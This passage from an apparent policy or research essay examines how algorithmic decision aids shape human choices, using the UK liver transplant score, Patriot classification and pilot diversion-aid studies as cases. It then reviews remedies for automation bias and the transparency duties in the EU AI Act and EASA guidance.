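The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain 20 more years from it. The score does not count years gained after the fifth year, and nearly all of that gain comes later.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point out a further effect of the horizon. About 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so most groups have an expected survival of about 4.5 years with a new liver. Because this first term hardly varies, the second term, expected survival without a transplant, decides the ranking. The two patients in the table differ in expected survival by only 0.2 years with the liver but by 1.3 years without it. The score that officials introduced to measure benefit therefore mostly measures how soon a patient would die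 without a transplant.

That may still be a defensible way to allocate livers. The lifetime figures assume that this liver is the younger patient's only chance, but the younger patient, with eight years to live, can probably wait for another, while the older patient, with three, may not be able to. Giving the first liver to the older patient could save both. The argument fails if the younger patient keeps ranking below other patients or becomes too ill for a transplant while waiting. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the five-year cap would understate the benefit for younger people, and that long waits also affect their careers and chances of having a family.

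The developers chose five years because data for that period were readily available and data for longer follow-up were not. American health systems similarly predicted costs in place of need because costs were easier to measure. Choosing a target this way can make a decision about priorities look like a technical detail. A working group had recommended the score in 2014, after NHS Blood and Transplant had asked it for a system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day of registration. These aims conflict when one patient is more urgent and another has more years to gain, and a short horizon largely favours the more urgent patient.

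### What happened to younger patients and patients with cancer

A liver specialist in Birmingham told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver through the score in three years, each as the patient in the country who would benefit most. If that is correct, the specialist overstated his claim.

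But the figure of 133 doesn't show that younger patients get a fair share. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records 2,389 transplants to named patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer in the scheme's first seven and a half years. That is roughly 950 in three years, so people aged 17 to 39 would have received about one in seven. Whether that is too few depends on how many of them were waiting and how ill they were. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites a BBC report that younger patients wait an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. Longer waits are expected when a score puts urgent patients first, so the difference alone doesn't show whether the ranking is unfair or working as intended. After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list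 became more equal across ages.

The official results are mixed. Depending on the year, 6 to 12 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme. First-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme has saved lives, but suspect that the reason is the national list or better measurement of need.

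Another fault was easier to recognize as a mistake. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) examined the score's results for patients with liver cancer. According to Narayanan and colleagues, it found that the score predicted longer survival without a transplant for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Patients with cancer therefore rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

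The developers used different data to build separate sets of models for patients with cancer and for everyone else. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the reference patient in one was a 51-year-old man registered in 2006, and in the other a 57-year-old man registered in 2009 with much better liver tests. No single weight was obviously wrong, and each model could look reasonable by itself. The absurdity appeared only when somebody changed "no cancer" to "cancer" for the same patient and compared the two scores.

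Officials updated the models in October 2022 to correct this. In May 2023 they also set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer. The policy in force since October 2025 still lists inpatient status among the 16 characteristics, so patients cannot tell from the list that it may have no weight. The list also includes the type of donor, which is labelled "mute" in a footnote because it currently never varies.

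The five-year horizon has not had a comparable correction. NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025, and the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to take part. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), several charities asked NHS Blood and Transplant to have the calculation peer reviewed and share it openly. The October 2025 version of the policy changed how many livers a centre may accept at once and when surgeons should split a liver between two patients, but kept the score. By November 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025), statisticians were still working on the effect of the review's recommendations.

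### Who can object, and to what

Doctors have little room to correct the ranking. A surgeon can decline a liver for the patient at the top of the list, but cannot accept it for another patient who seems to need it more. The policy allows for exceptional cases, yet Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient whom the *Financial Times* interviewed, found no way for her doctors to override the score and no appeals process. Automation bias is hardly possible in such a system, because the designers' criteria openly determine which patient is offered the liver, and nobody on the spot makes that choice.

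That gives patients a strong reason to want to examine the criteria, but the published list of characteristics did little to help Meredith. She discovered the effect of age through a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and one of the researchers who found the fault with cancer. Patients who don't understand the models can still use a calculator to alter one value and see how the score changes. Narayanan and colleagues argue that officials and the public pay too much attention to the inputs of such systems, and that the outcome being predicted, here five-year survival, often matters more.

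An objection also needs somebody with the power to act on it. The patient group had identified the problem with the horizon three years before the scheme began, but the Liver Advisory Group sets the policy. Its voting members are two clinicians from each transplant centre and one representative for child patients, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*. Pilots' unions, by contrast, take part in the committees that approve collision-avoidance logic by consensus. However, pilots may have had an easier case to make, because their interest in fewer false alerts and no collisions is close to everyone else's. Liver patients compete with one another, so any change to the horizon would help some and harm others.

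The committee can also protect groups of patients with rules outside the score. People with certain rarer complications of liver disease would rank low on the main list, so the computer assigns one donor in ten at random to a separate list ordered by waiting time. Narayanan and colleagues worry that prediction favours whatever is easy to calculate. Reserving a share of donors for young adults would be one way to act on a priority that the score leaves out, though someone would still have to choose the size of that share.

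Armed forces have a reason to keep classification thresholds secret. An enemy who knew how steep a descent must be for a radar system to classify it as an attack could fly just below that limit. Public accounts of the Patriot shootdown included some of the classification criteria, but outsiders cannot use them to work out how many friendly flights would match. DARPA-funded research on triage aids is more open, but it describes attributes used in experiments, which do not indicate the thresholds in fielded weapons.

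People outside the programme can check the criteria without revealing them to the enemy. Before a war, independent reviewers with security clearance could run recorded friendly flights through a classification system, much as ACAS X's developers ran recorded traffic through their own system, and report how often it raises a false alarm without publishing the limits it uses. Operators could then learn how far to trust the system even if they never saw those limits.

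The Patriot crew had about as little time as pilots who receive a collision alert, so the time-pressure argument for requiring people to follow fixed logic applies to both. But that requirement is much easier to justify when a false alarm does little harm. A pilot who obeys a false collision alert makes an unnecessary climb, while a Patriot crew that obeys a false missile warning may kill a friendly aircrew.

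## What operators ask to see, and which remedies have been tested

Publishing an aid's criteria helps operators only if the criteria answer the questions they have while using the aid. Zhang and colleagues asked pilots about this in interviews in 2023 and again after their simulator experiment in 2024. Other researchers have tested changes to aids that might make people less likely to follow bad advice.

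### Eight pilots and two mock-ups

The eight pilots in the 2023 interviews had flown an average of 10,279 hours. Seven flew for German airlines, and the eighth was a fighter pilot who also test-flew passenger aircraft. Zhang and colleagues began each two-hour session with a short version of the Critical Decision Method, in which an expert recounts one difficult incident and the interviewer goes back over it with detailed questions. Each pilot described a demanding diversion, or a simulator exercise if they had never diverted, and corrected a timeline the researchers had drawn.

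These accounts include criteria that a designer could easily miss. When Hamburg airport closed, one pilot landed at an airport along his route instead of at Hanover. He reasoned that if half of Hamburg's traffic went to Hanover, he might have to circle there until he had only minimum fuel and no other airport within reach. Part of his objection was this loss of options, which a table of airports has no column for. He also said that if the landing gear failed to come down, he would need to know whether the airport's fire service could evacuate 180 people. He doubted that any system could cover everything.

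The researchers then showed the pilots two mock-ups. One was the ranked table that supplied the values for the earlier three-airport example. The other, called Local Hints, ran throughout the flight and gave no rankings. It marked values that needed attention and explained each mark in a sentence. For example, it warned of heavy traffic at Frankfurt, but once the pilot entered a medical emergency, it showed a note that traffic now mattered less because the flight could declare an emergency. Pilots could learn from the note that the aid had changed a priority, and why, without seeing a formula.

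Seven of the eight pilots said the most valuable thing an aid could do was make relevant information readily available. Seven also said they would have to be able to rely on it. The researchers asked them to imagine that the airport that looked like the best option lay in a no-fly zone that the system had no information about. Several disliked having to watch for such gaps, and one said he would not use the system at all in that case, because it would occupy him more than making the decision himself.

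Yet five pilots brought up the risk of overreliance, six said they would double-check the aid, and five said they would decide for themselves before consulting it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this apparent contradiction arises because pilots want to fit an aid into their own reasoning rather than spend an emergency judging whether it is correct. That is plausible, but the pilots may also have been describing careful habits that they would have little time for in an emergency.

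### "Does this include reserves?"

After the 2024 experiment, 30 of the 32 pilots told Zhang and colleagues that the main benefit was a quick overview of a lot of information, which even the plain table provided. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot snapped their fingers to show how quickly a pilot might accept a recommendation of Hanover. Only half of the pilots had used a version with recommendations, so some were judging a feature they hadn't tried.

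Seventeen pilots wanted to know exactly what the aid took into account. They asked, for example, whether the time to an airport included the approach, whether the stopping margin on the runway allowed for a technical failure, and whether the fuel at the destination included the final reserve, which a crew must keep for emergencies. Far fewer asked why the aid had recommended a particular airport (three), why it had highlighted a value (four) or how it weighted the criteria (four).

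The question about reserves concerns what a number means, not how the aid turns numbers into a ranking. Suppose the table shows 50 minutes of fuel on arrival and the final reserve is 30 minutes. The crew can wait 20 minutes before landing if the 50 minutes include the reserve, or 50 minutes if the aid has already subtracted it. The crew could not tell which is the case from a full account of the scoring function. The account might give a fuel limit of 30 minutes, an airport score of (50 − 30) / 30 = 0.67 and a fuel weight of 0.2, all of which could be true in either case.

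The pilots of Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 likewise needed to know that their flight management system's predicted fuel consumption was based on a retracted landing gear. The system predicted fuel by a simple subtraction, and an explanation of that subtraction would have helped them little.

The small number of questions about weights does not mean that weights matter less, because only 16 pilots saw a ranking with weights. If all four questions came from this group, a quarter of its members asked. A pilot also has to suspect a problem before asking about it. In the three-airport example with equal weights, a kilometre on the ground counted as much as 13 minutes in the air, but nothing in the table would have prompted a pilot to ask about it.

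The pilots also disagreed about who should set limits. One wanted the aid to use only hard facts, such as wind and fuel, and leave soft factors, such as the company's wishes, to the crew. Another wanted it to assess when a situation was serious enough to justify landing outside a limit. No single design can satisfy both, so an airline would have to choose.

### What pilots say and what they do

Interviews can reveal which questions come up, but they are a poor way to find out which design leads to better decisions. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary report on the two mock-ups, said that pilots seemed to prefer the hints. In the full count a year later, five pilots preferred the ranked table and two preferred the hints. Four said they had not noticed a big difference in what the two mock-ups did. Most of those who chose the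 ranked table liked its tidier layout as well as its ranking, so the count is weak evidence of how pilots would want an aid to influence their decisions.

Stated habits are also uncertain evidence of behaviour, partly because pilots cannot report in an interview that they overlooked something they never thought of. Six of the eight pilots in 2023 said they would double-check an aid. Among different pilots a year later, six of the eight who had only recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic. Double-checking the table would not have revealed the traffic, so a sincere intention to check may not protect a pilot against a missing criterion.

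### Explanations

Explaining an aid's advice is the most common attempt to prevent overreliance, and it has had mixed results. The idea is that users who can see the reasons for a recommendation should notice when those reasons are poor. But Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people, including experts, trust an aid more even when it was wrong.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five studies, totaling 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A line drawn through a maze, for example, meets this condition because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which partial solutions made people less likely to accept wrong answers than no explanation did, and complete solutions reduced that likelihood further.

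A pilot can just as easily check a red cell that shows a crosswind of 20 knots against a limit of 15. But the pilot has to think through the whole situation to check that a ranking leaves out nothing important, and that takes about as much effort as deciding without the aid. So explanations are likely to help least when the aid leaves out a criterion.

Experts may also benefit less from explanations than beginners do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in tutoring, found that explanations could improve performance under certain conditions, particularly for novices. In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) cites early research in which explanations reduced some human biases but may have worsened others.

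An explanation could reveal a weight by stating the trade-off behind a ranking. For the three airports, it might read, "EDTY ranks above Frankfurt because one knot less crosswind and 200 metres less to the hospital outweigh five more minutes in the air." A pilot with a heart-attack patient on board could immediately reject that trade-off. The pilots in the 2024 experiment saw only coloured cells, which show whether an airport meets each limit but not the criteria's relative weights.

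### Stated confidence

Some aids display a confidence level with their advice so that users know when to look more closely. According to Zhang and colleagues, this has improved how people relied on the aids in several experiments and looks more promising than explanations. It works only if the confidence level is accurate, and models can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

A confidence figure also covers only the factors the aid includes. Suppose an aid gives a 90 per cent chance that Hanover meets all the aid's criteria, and there is an even chance that the airport is full, a factor the aid leaves out. If the two are independent, the chance that a crew can land there as planned is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. The aid's figure could therefore mislead the pilot even if it were perfectly calibrated for weather and fuel.

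A confidence figure has no clear meaning in a dispute about priorities, because such a dispute has no right answer. A figure showing how easily the ranking could change would be more useful. In the three-airport example, raising the weight of time from 0.333 to 0.35 moved Frankfurt past EDTY. A pilot who saw this would know that the order of the top two airports depended on a very small difference in priorities.

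An aid can also withhold its advice when it is unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examines whether this would make people who consider themselves experts more willing to accept the advice it does give. These people tend to reject even good advice, while novices tend to accept bad advice. But without timely feedback, users cannot tell whether the withheld advice would have helped, and crews rarely learn how choosing another airport would have turned out.

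### Asking for the user's decision first

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people stop and think before accepting an answer. Checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" are older examples from aviation and medicine. A decision aid with a forcing function usually asks for the user's own decision before showing its recommendation, or makes the user wait for the recommendation.

A pilot in the 2024 study compared this with good practice in the cockpit. If a captain announces a favourite airport and asks whether the first officer minds, the first officer will probably agree, so a good captain keeps quiet at first to get an independent opinion. Some pilots in the experiment similarly ignored the aid's recommendations until they had reached their own decision.

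*AI Watchdog* reports that forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations when people make single, separate decisions. But in a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric judgements of violence risk, three such designs failed to reduce bias. They did particularly badly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which users often found the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome. Zhang and colleagues add that users get no support while they make the first decision, although pilots most want help with gathering information. An aid could provide early support by showing the plain table first and adding recommendations later.

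In the Hamburg scenario, seven of the eight pilots with the plain table chose Berlin, so most pilots who had to decide first would probably start with a good choice. Nobody has tested how many would then switch to Hanover after seeing it at the top of the list. Those who stayed with Berlin for its shorter distance might be the easiest to persuade, because they had not thought of traffic either.

### Letting the operator change the criteria

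Editable criteria let operators adjust a recommendation instead of having to accept or reject all of it. A pilot can open the crosswind setting, see that the limit is 15 knots, and raise it if 20 would be acceptable. Five pilots in the 2024 study said they valued this. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study of clinicians who received treatment advice in several parts and could accept one part while overruling another.

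But pilots seldom used the option. Sixteen pilots could edit the criteria behind their recommendations in three scenarios each, and the researchers identified only five of the 48 decisions in which a pilot did so to see how the recommendations changed. Two were in the heart attack scenario, three in the closure of Hamburg and none in the engine failure. In most decisions, the pilots evidently worked with the researchers' defaults.

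Time pressure explains part of this. In the 2023 interviews, three of the eight pilots found setting the criteria too complex, and three said an aid must be useful without much configuration. One wanted a list of airports at the touch of a button in an emergency and would adjust the criteria only when there was time. An airline could reduce the burden by having crews review the settings before departure, as they already do with the planned alternate airport.

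The 2024 experiment cannot show whether editable criteria reduce overreliance, because pilots could edit the criteria in both versions that gave recommendations. Editing did not reveal how the criteria were weighted, which is presumably why some pilots asked. It also cannot help with a criterion that is missing from the list. One pilot suggested an empty column for factors the aid did not cover, but a pilot would have to think of a factor, such as traffic, before entering it. Another suggestion was for the aid to propose criteria the pilot may have forgotten, but this would help only if the designers had thought of them.

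When an aid infers the user's priorities from past choices, the user has even less chance to examine those priorities, so personalized criteria would need a similar display.

### Several options or none

Layton and colleagues suggested showing the best route on each side of a storm instead of only the best route overall. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) cites a randomized trial of a similar approach in medicine, which gave primary care physicians several suggested care alternatives.

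Showing the three highest-scoring options may add little variety, because all three are scored on the same criteria. The aid in the Hamburg scenario marked up to three airports and still left out Berlin. Listing the best option in each class guarantees more variety, but the designer has to define the classes.

Suppose an aid displays only the best airport on each criterion. Of the three airports, EDOG is the quickest to reach, and EDTY has the lightest crosswind and the nearest hospital. Frankfurt comes second on all three criteria, so it would not appear, although it is five minutes closer than EDTY and, unlike EDOG, stays within every limit. A pilot choosing between the two displayed airports would have to give up either time or safety margins and might not realize that a good compromise was available.

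An aid can also draw attention to information without recommending anything. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that guides pathologists to areas of a tissue image that may contain a tumour but does not reveal its classification. Its designers set the threshold low, accepting more false alarms so that the system would miss few tumours. If none of the marked areas contains cancer, the pathologist can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. The designers still made a value judgement when they weighed missed tumours against false alarms, but the pathologist can benefit from it without adopting the system's diagnosis.

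All the pilots in the 2024 study accepted hints in principle, and one called them "less patronizing" than recommendations. Seven added that highlights are useful only if they make sense. A short reason like those in the 2023 mock-up might have made it easier for pilots to dismiss the red mark on slightly wet runways.

*Evaluative AI*, a proposal by Tim Miller that Zhang and colleagues discuss, would go further by helping users weigh several hypotheses themselves. For a diversion, such an aid might list arguments for and against Hanover and Berlin without ranking the two. The pilot would then make the trade-off, but the list would cover traffic only if the designers had included it.

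### Remedies that reveal criteria and remedies that slow people down

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies into those that encourage users to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system. For an aid that ranks options, this division matters less than whether a remedy shows users anything about the ranking criteria.

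| Remedy | What it reveals about the ranking | Main cost | Tested with pilots in 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Weights and limits, if the explanation states them | Can increase trust in wrong advice | Only as coloured cells |
| Stated confidence | Nothing about priorities | Misleads if the aid is confidently wrong | No |
| Own decision first | Nothing | Time and frustration | No |
| Editable criteria | Criteria and limits | Time to adjust them | Yes, but not separately |
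| Best option of each class | Some of the trade-offs between options | More options to compare | No |
| Hints without a recommendation | Limits, through the highlights | Clutter and misleading highlights | Yes |

Asking users to decide before they see the aid's ranking can protect against a criterion missing from the aid, if they think of it themselves. But when a pilot disagrees with the ranking, deciding first does not show whether the cause is a wrong fact, a different priority or something the pilot forgot. Editable criteria can help identify the cause, but only if the pilot opens the settings. The two remedies could therefore work well together, with the pilot choosing first and the aid then showing which limit or weight would have to change for that choice to rank first.

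The 2024 experiment is the best available test of such remedies with experts who had to decide quickly, but it provides more evidence about the speed of their decisions than about the quality. The versions led to clearly different choices only in the Hamburg scenario, where pilots had plenty of time. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that any of the remedies improves pilots' choices under time pressure.

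Experiments without time pressure may overstate how well remedies work. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure. Those who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more. The AI may have made them confident, or they may have felt confident because its advice matched their own judgment, but in either case an operator's confidence is a poor sign that a remedy has worked.

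### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank emergency patients for care. It places most duties on the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and some on the deployer, the organization that uses it.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also include information that helps deployers interpret the output.

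Article 14 requires the provider to design and supply the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

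These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Neither article mentions weights or limits. A regulator or court might agree that nobody can interpret a ranking without them, but a provider could argue that a general description of the criteria is enough. Annex IV of the Act is more specific. It requires technical documentation to describe what the system is designed to optimize and how relevant its parameters are, but providers prepare this documentation for the authorities, not for the doctor or dispatcher who reads the ranking.

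Even information that reaches the deployer may not reach the operator in time. *Transparency Disclosure Framework*, a template for companies preparing to comply with the Act, proposes putting guidance on interpreting outputs in user guides and in-product help, but labels this an assumption. A user guide would be a poor place for a limit that matters in an emergency, as the gear-down restriction in the A310's manual showed. Kahn and colleagues give another example. In Tesla's 2023 recall of two million cars, a software update added warnings to the driver-assistance system. Owners received a text summary of the changes but did not have to read it.

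Awareness of automation bias also gives only modest protection, as the limited effect of Skitka's training showed. General warnings about an aid's limits may not be enough either. In the 2024 diversion study, most pilots who received only recommendations overlooked traffic, even though the researchers had warned them that the aid ignored anything missing from its table. The researchers gave every group this warning, so they could not measure how much it helped.

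The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, warns that organizations may assume human overseers will catch every anomaly, and that this assumption can encourage overreliance (EDPS, 2025). A hospital that has appointed an overseer might then feel less need to examine the weights.

The Act also leaves out some of the systems for which these questions matter most, including purely military ones such as Patriot. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules defined by people, so a hand-tuned scoring function like the one in the diversion study might fall outside it too. The weights in such a function can be as debatable as those learned from data.

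### What EASA asks of aviation applicants

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to aviation products, but Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI must take the Act's requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing these rules. It describes its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice covers data-driven systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the specifications to the rules for each part of aviation.

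EASA also publishes guidance for applicants. Its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2*, from March 2024, covers machine learning, including how to explain a system's output. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that would add other techniques, among them symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. The consultation closed on 12 August. The change could bring some hand-built aids within the guidance, although a simple weighted sum may still count as ordinary software.

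In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) said that users, organizations and authorities should have the information they need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The amount of explanation should suit the situation. Applicants should also define a realistic role for the human, including training, alerts and ways to override the system, because simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

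Several of the questions that EASA suggests authorities ask would have been useful in earlier cases. "What should the system not be used for?" applies to the A310's fuel prediction with the landing gear down. Asking whether the tests covered abnormal conditions might have revealed that a diversion aid ignores traffic when a large airport closes. But a good answer in an approval file helps the crew only if it also appears on the display or in their training.

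EASA's classification could also underestimate the influence of a ranking. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that it classifies AI systems by their level of authority, with their effect on safety as an additional criterion. An aid that only recommends airports would belong to Level 1, for systems that assist people, because the pilot makes the decision. In the Hamburg scenario, however, all the pilots who saw only recommendations avoided Berlin, while nearly all those who saw the plain table chose it. An aid with no formal authority can considerably influence the outcome, so its effect on safety deserves at least as much attention as its level.

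Verification has a similar problem. EASA suggests that an organization's AI tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If an airline's dispatchers used such a tool to rank alternate airports, they could verify every distance, time and fuel figure in the list without checking the weights behind the ranking. To check those, they would have to rank the airports by their own priorities before seeing the tool's ranking.

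EASA's September paper, like the two articles of the AI Act, does not require weights and limits to appear on the operator's screen. Its reference to a system's "assumptions" comes closest, since a default weight is an assumption about what matters, and the paper includes users among those who need to understand it. An authority could cite that wording to ask an applicant to display the weights, but the applicant could reasonably reply that describing them in the training material is enough.
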